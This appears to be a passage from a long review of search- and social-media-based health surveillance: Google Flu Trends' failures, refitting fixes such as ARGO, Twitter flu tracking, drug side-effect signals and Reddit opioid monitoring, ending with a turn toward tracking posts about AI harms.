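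Retraining would have left the other half of the overestimate, so something about that winter differed even from the recent data. News coverage is the most plausible explanation. Overall, the evidence fits a slow upward drift that began by 2011, plus a surge of worried searching in 2012/13. The 47% is only a rough guide to how much each contributed, because retraining on nine years of data would only partly correct for a recent change, and might also have happened to pick queries that the news affected less.

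*The Parable of Google Flu* distinguished such changes by the provider from deliberate manipulation by users. Political campaigns had already used tricks to make their candidates trend on Twitter, and other people had used social media to spread rumours about share prices. Lazer and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had manipulated GFT, but they expected the temptation to grow as monitoring improved. Manipulation to inflate a count also raises f, but the people behind it can adapt to any filter.

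### Winter, and one epidemic unlike another

Overfitting is mainly an explanation for the missed wave in 2009. *The Parable of Google Flu* called the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". In the equation, part of W × f, the matching searches by people without flu, rose every winter along with H, and the fitting could not separate the two. When flu arrived in April, the winter part of those searches was missing.

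The original list of queries supports this. Strep throat, antibiotics and cold remedies made up 40% of its search volume, and people search for all of these in an ordinary winter. Lazer and colleagues also cited the high school basketball queries, which they said Google had weeded out by hand. This is weaker evidence, because by Google's account those queries fell below the cut-off of 45 without anyone removing them. Cook and colleagues answered the general criticism by pointing to the season held back from the fitting, but testing the model on one more winter could not show whether it was detecting flu or just winter.

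Overfitting to winter doesn't explain 2012/13, when the flu came in winter and the estimates were too high.

Epidemics also differ in whom they affect. The 2009 virus affected an unusually young population and spread very unevenly across the country. Children rarely look up their own symptoms, and Olson and colleagues give the example of an adult searching on behalf of a sick child in another state. A different mix of patients can change both d and s even if no one behaves differently.

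In *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) compared GFT with laboratory tests for the virus itself from 2003 to 2008, before the pandemic. GFT's correlation with the test results was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for CDC's own ILI figures. Most of the outlying weeks came from the early and intense 2003/04 season. The researchers suggested that a season like that changes how people search, when they see a doctor and whom doctors test.

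The 2003/04 season is also a reason to doubt that the epidemic itself caused the error in 2012/13. Both were early seasons dominated by A/H3N2 viruses, and they were about equally intense according to doctors' reports, but the updated model gave a much higher estimate for 2012/13. Its estimate for 2003/04 was made in hindsight, but the comparison still suggests that how people searched, or what Google showed them when they did, had changed in those nine years.

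### Why there is no final verdict

Settling the matter would require checking which queries rose, when, and whether each rise followed a news story or a change to the search page, which only Google could do. Olson and colleagues wrote that because Google had not disclosed the queries, it was difficult to identify the reasons for GFT's poor performance or to recommend improvements.

Google had a reason to keep the queries secret. When *The New York Times* printed one of the real queries in its story about the 2008 launch, traffic on that query rose immediately, according to Copeland and colleagues. But this concern hardly applies to the measure of news coverage on which Google based its explanation, and Lazer and colleagues complained that Google had not released the data or said where they came from.

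The researchers also found more basic problems in what Google had published. The few example queries did not seem to match either GFT's estimates or CDC's data. A file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's, which they could confirm only by finding an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive. For October 6, 2013, one Google page gave an estimate of 1.4% of visits and another gave 0.3%, supposedly from the same model. The researchers tried to ask Google about this but couldn't find anyone to answer.

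Google's statements about retraining also conflict. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, wrote that the original model "was retrained just once per year". The 2013 update, which Stefansen co-wrote, says that Google had not retrained it annually. Kandula and Shaman list revisions in 2009, August 2013 and August 2014, with none in between, which supports the 2013 statement.

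### The last two seasons

In 2013 Google announced two fixes. It would reduce the influence of certain queries when flu was prominent in the news, and it would use a regression method called Elastic Net, which gives each query its own weight so that a single popular query can't dominate the total. It is unclear whether Google put both into use, because Stefansen later described the 2013/14 model as retrained but "still using the original method".

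The estimates came down, but Lazer and colleagues found that they were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above CDC's. They also saw a risk in the first repair. A severe epidemic gets heavy news coverage, so a model that discounts searches whenever flu is in the news could underestimate it.

For the 2014/15 season, Google rebuilt the US model to use the CDC's latest figures as the season went on, as many of the best methods in the research literature already did. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement, with errors that season similar to those in several earlier seasons. On August 3, 2015, members of the Flu Trends team and other researchers published *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), which proposed better models.

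Google closed the public service that same month. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (August 20, 2015), the team wrote that it would stop maintaining its own website and supply search data directly to research groups, including Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital with Harvard, and CDC's Influenza Division. The old estimates would stay publicly available to download. The announcement gave no reason for the closure and did not mention the errors.

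## 2014 onwards: repair by regular refitting to official data

Until its last season, GFT's formula did not use the figures CDC kept publishing. In their 2014 critique, Lazer and colleagues estimated how much less accurate this had made its estimates. They compared the mean absolute error (the average size of the miss, regardless of direction) of three ways of estimating the current ILI percentage.

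| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GFT alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both, plus GFT's recent errors | 0.232 |

The second method projected forward from older CDC figures, without search data, and its average error was about a third smaller than GFT's. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate than GFT. Adding GFT's estimates and recent errors to this method cut the average error by another quarter, so searches contained information that the older figures lacked. GFT's errors persisted from week to week, so they were fairly easy to subtract once measured.

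### A forecast from one number

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tried an even simpler method, predicting that this week's ILI percentage would equal the latest one CDC had published. From March 2007 to August 2015, this forecast missed by 0.20 percentage points on average, compared with 0.38 for GFT. With CDC's figures as first published, before late reports came in, the average errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

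Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the last-value forecast's success to its simplicity. It ignores past seasons, so it can't overfit to them, and it isn't affected by searches from people worried about flu. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the Oxford economist Castle (2021) replied that what matters is how fast a method adapts. When the usual level of illness shifts, a model fitted to the old level keeps predicting too high or too low. The last-value forecast misses once and then starts from the new level, but a complex model can also be built to adjust.

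Castle adds that the last-value forecast fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If ILI doubled every week, the forecast would be half the true figure, just when officials most needed a good estimate. This weakness is hard to see in an average over eight years of mostly quiet weeks. The forecast is still a useful minimum standard, and GFT didn't meet it.

### One refitting step

Recalibration means regularly refitting a model to the newest reference data. This example uses invented numbers and a very simple model, in which the ILI percentage equals a coefficient b times the number of matching searches per 10,000. Suppose b was 0.40 when engineers first fitted the model, and a change to the search page has since led people with flu to search more. It is the end of week 5, and CDC's figures go up to week 4.

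| | Matching searches per 10,000 | ILI, from CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 8 | 2.0% |
| Week 2 | 9 | 2.2% |
| Week 3 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Week 4 | 12 | 3.0% |
| Week 5 | 14 | not yet published |

With the old coefficient, the estimate for week 5 is 0.40 × 14 = 5.6%. Refitting means finding the b that minimises the sum of the squared errors over the last four weeks. For this model, the answer is the sum of searches times ILI, divided by the sum of the squared searches:

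**b = (8 × 2.0 + 9 × 2.2 + 10 × 2.6 + 12 × 3.0) / (8² + 9² + 10² + 12²) = 97.8 / 389 ≈ 0.25**

The new estimate is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5%. If the CDC then publishes 3.4% for week 5, week 5 replaces week 1 in the window and b hardly changes.

Refitting corrected for the increase in searching without anyone needing to know its cause, because the increase had already lasted several weeks. It can't correct for a sudden burst. If a news story had pushed week 5's searches up to 21, the refitted model would have estimated 5.3%, and nobody could have measured the error until CDC's next report. The next refit would have lowered b to 0.20. If searching had returned to normal in week 6, that week's estimate would have been about a fifth too low.

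A short window adapts quickly but gives the model little data. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) tried windows from 4 to 32 weeks. Adding GFT to a model of past ILI figures reduced the average error by 16.0% with the longest window and 52.7% with the shortest. The 52.7% reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the model without GFT did unusually badly with only four weeks of data. Its median error was 0.137 percentage points, compared with about 0.095 for the longer windows. With GFT added, the median error was between 0.067 and 0.082 for every window.

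### ARGO: a separate weight for each search term

The best-known repair appeared in 2015, when Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined past ILI figures with individual search terms. ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". An autoregression predicts a series from its own past values. The formula for week t is:

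**y(t) = μ + α₁y(t−1) + … + α₅₂y(t−52) + β₁X₁(t) + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀(t) + ε(t)**

Here y is the logit of the ILI percentage. The first group of terms covers its values over the past 52 weeks, including the same week a year earlier. X₁ to X₁₀₀ are the logarithms of the current week's search volumes for 100 queries. The α and β coefficients are weights, μ sets the general level, and ε is the error.

Yang and colleagues refitted all of this every week to the previous 104 weeks. That leaves 153 unknown coefficients and only 104 data points, so infinitely many combinations would fit the past perfectly, and most of them would be useless for the next week. They therefore chose the coefficients that minimise:

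**sum of squared errors + λ × (|α₁| + … + |α₅₂| + |β₁| + … + |β₁₀₀|)**

The second part is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, known as an L1 penalty or lasso, and λ sets its strength. A term stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. When the predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and removes any that is smaller than that. If the amount is 0.10, a coefficient of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.08 becomes exactly zero.

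The candidate terms came from Google Correlate. The list for the first year of estimates included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", but ARGO often gave such terms a weight of zero. It kept an average of 14 of the 100 terms each week, because most added little once the model had last week's ILI figure. Because each term has its own weight, ARGO can also drop a term that stops tracking flu, as searches for complications such as bronchitis did in 2009, without affecting the others.

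Yang and colleagues reported each method's error as a multiple of the last-value forecast's error. Converted to percentage points, the mean absolute errors are:

| | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012/13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| GFT | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.63 |
| Last three ILI figures plus GFT | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Last three ILI figures | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
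| Latest ILI figure only | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Over the whole period, ARGO's average error was about a third of GFT's and 30% below that of the simple autoregression on the last three ILI figures. Adding GFT to that autoregression hardly reduced its error, except during the pandemic, when the combination did slightly better than ARGO. But Yang and colleagues point out that GFT's figures for 2009 may come partly from a model that Google had fitted to those same weeks.

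Search data helped most in estimating week-to-week changes. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in ILI was 0.76 for ARGO and 0.39 for the simple autoregression, whose estimates tend to lag.

Yang and colleagues produced all these estimates in hindsight, and they designed ARGO after seeing GFT fail in 2012/13. They also tested ARGO using only the CDC figures available each week, before later revisions. Its average error was 0.14 points, while that of the last-value forecast rose to 0.25.

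ARGO could still be wrong for a week or so. It underestimated ILI in the week ending May 2, 2009, when data from past seasons pulled the estimate down, and corrected itself the following week as it gave more weight to searches. In 2012/13 it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four for GFT. The mathematical argument for ARGO assumes that each week's search volume depends only on how much ILI there is that week. News coverage and changes to the search engine both break this assumption, and ARGO can adjust only after CDC's figures show the error.

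### How much searches add to a good model

Kandula and Shaman tested how useful GFT's estimates are after a model corrects their errors. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It estimated each week's ILI from GFT's figure for that week and the previous three weeks of GFT and CDC data. In four ordinary seasons, this lowered the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. In 2012/13, it lowered the mean squared error by 89%, which reduced the typical error from about 2.4 percentage points to 0.8.

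Kandula and Shaman also write that corrected GFT was more accurate than CDC's own first figures, but their tables don't support this. Over the five seasons, the mean squared error ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 for CDC's first figures and from 0.15 to 0.62 for corrected GFT. Kandula and Shaman seem to have compared corrected GFT with a one-week-ahead forecast made from CDC data, which was less accurate than corrected GFT on average.

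Corrected GFT was useful mainly because it gave an estimate a week before CDC's. When Kandula and Shaman added corrected GFT to a model that forecast ILI one to four weeks ahead, the mean squared error fell by about 20%. Uncorrected GFT generally made the forecasts worse when the 2012/13 season was included, and made little difference when that season was left out.

The gain is smaller for some purposes. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, noted that four of the seven models in the second year of CDC's flu forecasting challenge used internet data, but the two best did not. Osthus and colleagues then added search-based nowcasts to a leading model of their own that had used only ILI figures. Its forecasts for the next few weeks improved the most, though some made in December and early January got worse.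 Forecasts of the season's peak improved only a little, and even perfect nowcasts would not have helped them much more.

### COVID-19 and current practice

COVID-19 was a harder test because models had no earlier seasons to learn from and the disease was constantly in the news. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (Velichko and Mahmoud, 2026) examined whether adding search data improved forecasts that already used past official data. Adding searches for "loss of smell" reduced the error in forecasts of reported cases by about 10%, but adding searches for "covid test" did not improve forecasts of the share of positive tests.

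In the earlier studies reviewed, searches about loss of smell often came one to three weeks before reported cases, but sometimes they came at the same time or later, especially after news coverage had made the symptom widely known. Searches that precede cases in one wave may therefore not do so in the next.

The lead also depends on the reference measure. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (Asplin, Fyles and colleagues, 2025) compared searches with a survey that asked 111,752 people in England about their symptoms in the winter of 2023/24. Searches lagged behind symptoms by 3 to 12 days, although the study may have overestimated how long symptoms last, which would exaggerate the lag. Searches can lag behind symptoms and still be ahead of the official case count. After allowing for the lag, the correlation between growth rates in searches and symptoms was 0.81 for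 sore throat but only 0.25 for shortness of breath.

Search data now tends to be one of several sources used to detect outbreaks, as opposed to estimating their size. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, tested 12 daily data streams on COVID-19 waves in the United States. With three weeks of data and a 5% false positive rate for each stream, case counts, hospital admissions and insurance claims each detected 80–95% of the waves. The Google search streams did much worse individually, but combining weak or middling streams detected considerably more waves than the best of them alone. The three strongest streams had an advantage because Lyu and colleagues also used them to define when a wave had occurred.

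Choosing search terms remains difficult. Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from pandemics*, grouped flu searches by how they rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic, then used one group of nine terms to estimate flu in later seasons. These estimates had an R² between 0.90 and 0.97, while random sets of nine terms averaged between 0.56 and 0.81. A lasso did about as well but selected different terms in different seasons. For COVID-19, the team used a version of ARGO with a 12-week window, which failed to predict the largest peak.

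Some researchers use searches as their measure of disease. *Paediatric invasive group A streptococcal infections and associations with viral infections*, a study of 15 European countries, used monthly Google interest in "flu" and "bronchiolitis" to represent the spread of flu and RSV, a virus that often causes bronchiolitis in infants. It cites earlier research in which searches tracked laboratory counts and emergency visits. But its data ran from 2018 to March 2024, and COVID-19 may well have changed how people searched for respiratory illness during those years.

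### The reference measure has to keep its meaning

All of these repairs need a reference measure that arrives regularly and measures the same thing each week. ARGO uses 104 weekly figures at a time. If the reference were a yearly survey, collecting 104 figures would take about a century, and drift could continue for a year before anyone could measure it.

Refitting can work with imperfect official data because the figures eventually settle and each refit can use the corrected versions. Osthus and colleagues found that CDC had revised its first ILI figures by up to 25%, but that most revisions were under 5% after ten weeks. Even small revisions can matter for some questions. In one region, a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point moved the recorded peak of the 2014/15 season by more than a month.

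A lasting change in what the reference measures is a more serious problem, because refitting keeps the estimates close to the reference even if it no longer tracks the illness. Suppose half the people who would have gone to a clinic with flu start treating themselves at home, while other visits stay the same. ILINet's percentage will fall by almost half. If people search as much as before, a refitted model will soon match the lower figures and show a decline in flu that hasn't happened.

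Something similar happened with COVID-19 when home tests gradually replaced laboratory tests and most countries had no systematic way to collect the results. Mesquita and colleagues used US case data only up to May 2023, because officials then changed how they gathered and reported cases so much that training a model became very difficult. The English survey was a better reference because it didn't depend on who sought care or a test, but it ran for less than four months.

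The United States had weekly ILI figures, so searches mainly gave it an estimate a week or two earlier. Searches would be more valuable where no such figures exist, but a model there would have nothing to refit to. The same is true of Reddit posts about AI harms.

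## From 2010: social-media posts as signals of illness and drug side effects

Around 2010, researchers began counting public posts much as Google counted searches. Most used Twitter (now X), whose users wrote short messages that anyone could read.

A search is private and only a few words long, so "flu symptoms" looks the same whoever types it. Posts usually contain more context. *Separating Fact from Fear* (Lamb, Paul and Dredze, 2013) gives the examples "Robbie might have swine flu. I'm worried" and "A little worried about the swine flu epidemic!" The wording is similar, but only the first is about a possible case. People can tell such posts apart and train software to do the same. Outsiders can also check how the software classifies them, whereas nobody outside Google could check GFT this way because its queries were secret.

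People on social media choose what to tell an audience, so how often they post about a health problem depends on how embarrassing or topical it is, as well as on who uses the site. Posts also come from fewer people than searches do. One of the best Twitter systems found only 4,800 tweets about flu infections in New York City over eight months, or about 140 a week. Chance alone would typically move a weekly count that small by about 12.

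### Telling the sick from the worried

Lamb, Paul and Dredze, at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to count only the tweets that reported an infection. They paid online workers to label tweets that contained words such as "flu" and "worried", then corrected 13.5% of the labels by hand. Of the 11,990 tweets in the final set, 53% reported that someone had the flu. The other 47% showed only awareness of the flu, such as fear of catching it or plans to get a flu shot.

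The team used these examples to train software, ran it on billions of tweets and compared the weekly counts with the CDC's ILI figures. The table gives the correlations.

| | August 2009 to August 2010 | December 2011 to August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| GFT | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Tweets with flu keywords | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| All tweets about flu | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Tweets reporting an infection | 0.99 | 0.80 |
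| Tweets reporting the author's own infection | 0.98 | 0.67 |

In the pandemic year, even a plain keyword count followed the epidemic closely. Sorting the tweets helped much only in the second period, when flu was mild and a larger share of the tweets about it had other causes. GFT still did better than any of the Twitter counts, but Google had far more data and had fitted its model to ILI figures, whereas the Twitter software was trained only on labelled tweets. Researchers could therefore build the same kind of detector for harms that have no official weekly figures, though they could not check its counts against such figures.

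Counting only people who reported their own flu made the results worse, and Lamb and colleagues didn't know why. About 30% of the labelled infection tweets were about someone else. Some of these were probably about children, who rarely tweet, so leaving out those tweets may have removed real cases.

The paper concludes that deeper analysis of language improves results, but most of the benefit seems to have come from asking the annotators a better question. Grammatical features raised the software's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.789 to 0.799 at separating infection from awareness. For the flu counts, the team used a simpler version that relied mostly on short word sequences.

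On June 11, 2009, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, tweets showing awareness rose by 282% and tweets reporting infections by 53%. The number of sick people can't have grown by half overnight, so the news strongly affected even the sorted count. Either the software counted some worried tweets as infections (a rise in W × f), which a better filter would fix, or the announcement prompted more sick people to post (a rise in d), which filtering would not fix.

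### Twitter in the season when GFT overshot

The 2012/13 flu season, when GFT's estimates rose to about twice the true level, was a good test of the idea. In *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) described a system they had built and started running before the season. The system collected tweets containing any of 269 health-related keywords and passed them through three filters in turn.

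| Filter keeps tweets that are about | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 90% | 32% |
| Flu | 67% | 87% |
| An actual infection | 74% | 87% |

The first filter discarded about two-thirds of the relevant tweets. The team accepted this because plenty remained and losing a constant share doesn't distort a trend. The system then divided the number of infection tweets by the number of all tweets in a random sample.

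The last row also helps to explain the jump in June 2009. At those rates, and with the mix of tweets in the labelled set, about a third of the awareness tweets would be counted as reports of infection, enough to produce the whole 53% rise. The real share was probably smaller, because the labelled tweets had been chosen for words like "worried" and were harder to sort than most.

From October 2012 to May 2013, the weekly share of infection tweets correlated at 0.93 with the CDC's ILI figures, compared with 0.75 for a keyword count. In the 13 weeks when ILI changed by more than the average amount, the system got the direction right in 11 (85%) and the keyword count in 6 (46%). New York City's health department ran its own blind evaluation using emergency department visits and found a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for keywords.

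The correlation of 0.93 doesn't show that Twitter did better than GFT. Olson and colleagues' R² of 0.90 for GFT in the same season corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. Both measures rose in winter and fell in spring. Broniatowski and colleagues knew that this shared pattern could inflate the correlation, so they removed it by comparing the changes in the week-to-week changes. The correlation was then 0.82 for infection tweets and 0.78 for keywords, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

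Better evidence comes from days when flu was in the news. Keyword counts jumped after a CDC press release on December 3, around New Year, and again on April 5, when CDC held a press conference about bird flu in China, but the count of infection tweets rose slightly or not at all. Google blamed GFT's error on sustained worry about flu prompted by news coverage, and the Twitter system seems to have been much less sensitive to such worry.

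Broniatowski and colleagues never converted their count into a percentage of doctor visits, so it gave no estimate of the level of flu that could be wrong. Testing for drift would require comparing several seasons on one scale, and the earlier Twitter study couldn't do that either because it had collected its two periods of tweets differently. The system therefore supports the second use of a count, tracking the rise and fall of a known problem, but not estimating the problem's size. Its tweets rose and fell at the same time as doctor visits, so, like GFT, it was ahead of CDC's reports only because they were published after a delay.

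### One hospital in Baltimore

ILI includes infections other than flu, so Broniatowski, Dredze and colleagues also compared tweets and GFT with laboratory-confirmed flu in *Using Social Media to Perform Local Influenza Surveillance in an Inner-City Hospital* (2015). They used weekly cases from the emergency department of one Baltimore hospital between November 2011 and March 2014. Their models combined the hospital's past figures with tweets, GFT or both, and they ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC). A closer fit lowers the AIC, each extra parameter raises it, and a lower score is better.

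For confirmed cases at the hospital, the best model with tweets scored 620, the best with GFT 596 and the best with both 594 (lower is better). The difference of 24 between Twitter and GFT is large on this scale, but the difference of 2 between GFT and the combination is very small, even though the paper presents the combination as the best model. For ILI, GFT alone was best at the hospital, regional and national levels.

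GFT could do well even though the period included 2012/13 because the models' weight for GFT was fitted to the data, so a constant overestimate did no harm. The models also smoothed over several weeks, which the researchers thought cancelled out bursts of news, though they warned that smoothing would also hide a short burst of real flu. Tweets were better for local detail, since tweets from Baltimore fitted the hospital's confirmed cases better than national tweets did, while local GFT estimates did worse than national ones. These results show how well the models fitted past data from one hospital, not how well they would have predicted new cases.

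Researchers could run such systems only as long as Twitter supplied the data. In 2020, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) published epitweetr, a tool for detecting health threats from tweets. It later discontinued the tool because X changed its data access terms, according to ECDC's *episomer vignette*.

### Side effects and voluntary reports

Drug side effects are the closest older parallel to harms from AI products. In both cases, a company sells a product to millions of people, a few of them are harmed in ways that earlier tests missed, and the authorities rely largely on voluntary reports to find out. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to national agencies, and the World Health Organization's database VigiBase collects these reports from around the world. Most side effects are never reported. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*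 cites an estimate that 78% to 99% of side effects in France went unreported from 1997 to 2002.

So the official data has an unknown posting rate too. Drug-safety staff partly get around this by comparing reports with one another. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

**PRR = share of the drug's reports that mention the effect ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it**

Suppose an agency has 2,000 reports about a drug and 40 of them, or 2%, mention hair loss. If 0.5% of the reports about other drugs mention hair loss, the ratio is 4, and someone should look into it. The reporting rate cancels out if patients report twice as many side effects of every kind, so the ratio stays the same, but not if people become more willing to report one effect of one drug. If a television programme about the drug's effect on hair doubled the hair-loss reports to 80, the ratio would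 rise to 7.8 with no additional hair loss.

### Do posts reveal side effects earlier?

The European project WEB-RADR applied such measures to social media on a large scale. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) searched millions of Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 for 75 drugs and two lists of side effects that experts or regulators had since recognised. They did the same with VigiBase reports from those years.

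The researchers tested whether the measures scored real side effects higher than pairs of drugs and effects with no known link. The result is usually summarized as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen real side effect scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with no known link. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers also counted how many real side effects each source would have flagged before the date the list recorded them as known.

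| | 200 validated safety signals | 62 changes to US drug labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, Twitter and Facebook | 0.47–0.53 | 0.48–0.53 |
| AUC, VigiBase | 0.64–0.69 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Flagged early, Twitter and Facebook (at best) | 31 (16%) | 4 (6%) |
| Flagged early, VigiBase | 66 (33%) | 17 (27%) |

VigiBase did only moderately well, but the posts did no better than guessing. This makes the 31 early detections weaker evidence, since a method that flags real and false pairs equally often will flag some real ones early by luck. Caster and colleagues concluded that such broad statistical searching "performs poorly" and should not displace other drug-safety work.

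WEB-RADR's negative result may reflect its software as much as the posts. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, objects that WEB-RADR found side effects mostly by matching strings of text, a very basic method even then. The reviewers think this severely weakens the negative conclusion. They also point out that WEB-RADR saw some value in posts for neglected subjects such as drug use in pregnancy.

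A smaller, earlier study, *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals* (Pierce, Bouri and colleagues, 2017), used a more careful method. Its team, which included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), took ten safety problems that the FDA had recently identified and looked for each one in posts from the two years before the FDA noticed it. They used a dictionary of 8,857 everyday phrases, such as "I look like a lobster" for reddened skin, and doctors read the most promising posts.

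The researchers began with 935,246 posts. Software picked out 98,252 that resembled reports of a side effect, and the team selected 13 of these for a medical assessment. The 13 posts contained enough information to justify investigating two of the ten problems, and only one of the two had appeared on social media before it appeared in the FDA's own database. The researchers had also dropped one candidate drug, the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), because it had too many posts to review. For these rare and serious effects, the main problem seems to have been that people wrote too few useful posts, which better software can't fix.

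Specialised health forums have a better record. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box*, a review of 14 studies, describes signals that appeared, mostly in such forums, between three months and nine years before regulators acted. But regulators often act long after the first official reports reach their databases, so a signal can precede a regulator's decision and still come later than those reports.

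People who write on a forum may also differ from those in the official reports. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared reviews on the website AskaPatient with reports to the FDA. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, the reviewers were about ten years younger on average, and 2.5% of their pain complaints were serious, compared with 38.2% in the FDA reports. A forum like this could be better for noticing common, minor side effects than those that put people in hospital.

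These studies suggest that even discovery, the least demanding of the three uses, fails when the harm is rare and people discuss it in scattered places, or when the software can't recognise their descriptions of it.

### How publicity multiplies reports

Drug-safety researchers use the term "notoriety bias" for the effect of the television programme in the example. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* explains that attention from the media or regulators prompts people to report a known side effect, so more reports don't necessarily mean that the effect has become more common. Official warnings can also increase reporting. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after the problem received attention in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction,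 Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. Although the condition was real, reports may have increased because doctors had learned to look for it.

In 2017 New Zealand's government switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the side-effect reports that reached the national monitoring centre.

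Before any news coverage, the centre received an average of 6 reports a month. The average rose to about 26 after newspaper stories in early 2018, and to 79 in the four months from September, when the country's most-watched news programme broadcast the first of four items on the switch. August and the first three months of 2019 together brought only 24 reports, again 6 a month, although nothing about the drug had changed in that time.

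Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programme had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, and reports of dizziness, which it hadn't mentioned, rose from 0.2 to 7. The coverage therefore affected how much people reported and, to some extent, what they reported.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect start to feel it or blame the drug for an ordinary symptom. If so, part of the surge came from a rise in H, because more people did feel unwell, though the news caused this and not the drug. Patients who had felt unwell for months may also have learned from television that they could report it, which would have raised d. A count of reports can't separate a rise in H from a rise in d. Even at 79 reports a month, only about one patient in 570 was reported, so a small change in people's willingness to report could have multiplied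 the total. A well-publicised case could affect posts about chatbots in the same way.

### Street drugs on Reddit

Reddit's best-tested use in health surveillance is for tracking illegal drugs. People can write about such drugs more easily under pseudonyms, and official figures on overdose deaths arrive months late. In *Monitoring the opioid epidemic via social media discussions*, Smith, Lavertu and colleagues (2025) followed 1,689,039 users whose home state they could guess because each had posted in only one local forum, such as r/Philadelphia. They compared the share of these users' comments that mentioned an opioid with the CDC's overdose death rates.

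For synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, the correlation between Reddit comments and deaths was 0.89, or 0.59 after the researchers removed the long-term trend. It was highest with no lag, so comments rose at the same time as deaths, not before them. The comments were again useful because they were available sooner than official figures. To simulate real use, Smith and colleagues estimated each month's death rate from CDC figures that were six months old, then added the previous month's Reddit comments to the model. Adding the comments reduced the average error by 14% for synthetic opioids, but brought no significant improvement for heroin or for natural and semi-synthetic opioids such as morphine and oxycodone.

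In that last group, Reddit did seem to lead by five months. But the correlation was only 0.25 once the trend was removed, and the group included naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. Naloxone accounted for nearly a fifth of the group's mentions across all of Reddit. People may discuss an antidote because of a public health campaign, so this lead is weak evidence of early warning.

The method failed in 2020 and 2021, when overdose deaths rose sharply. The number of opioid comments rose too, but the total number of comments (N in the equation for flagged posts) grew so much during the pandemic that the opioid share levelled off or fell. Smith and colleagues left out these two years when calculating the correlations with deaths, which makes Reddit look more reliable than it was. The share moved back in line with deaths in 2022, but an official relying on Reddit alone would have missed the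 worst of the increase while it was happening.

The researchers also counted every mention, without separating people who used opioids from people who were talking about them, a distinction that had mattered greatly on Twitter. They saw no sign that news coverage had affected the counts. With those reservations, the study supports using Reddit to follow a trend in normal times. It also gives some support to using Reddit to estimate a level, but only in a model that is continually corrected with CDC figures.

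Reddit is more useful for noticing drugs that official systems don't yet track. In *Identifying New/Emerging Psychoactive Substances at the Time of COVID-19*, researchers looked for 18 new substances on several sites. They found Reddit threads about 16 of them, some from as early as 2018. They found 7 on Twitter, 4 of them only on sellers' profiles. The researchers already knew the names, and searching for a known name is much easier than spotting an unknown one among millions of posts.

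The US National Drug Early Warning System now continuously tracks drug-related keywords in about 80 subreddits and detected an increase in mentions of nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids, between 2023 and 2024, according to *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit*. Toxicology laboratories can then test samples for the drug, which takes some laboratory time if the alarm is false but gives doctors something specific to look for if it is real.

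## 2023 to 2026: scoring the mood of Reddit posts about AI

A tracker can count mentions of a drug because people who write about it usually name it, but people harmed by a chatbot may have no word for what happened to them. Many researchers who study Reddit posts about AI have measured tone instead. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of them combined a topic model with sentiment analysis. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) reports that their results were mixed, and that they varied with the site, the period, the community and the method.

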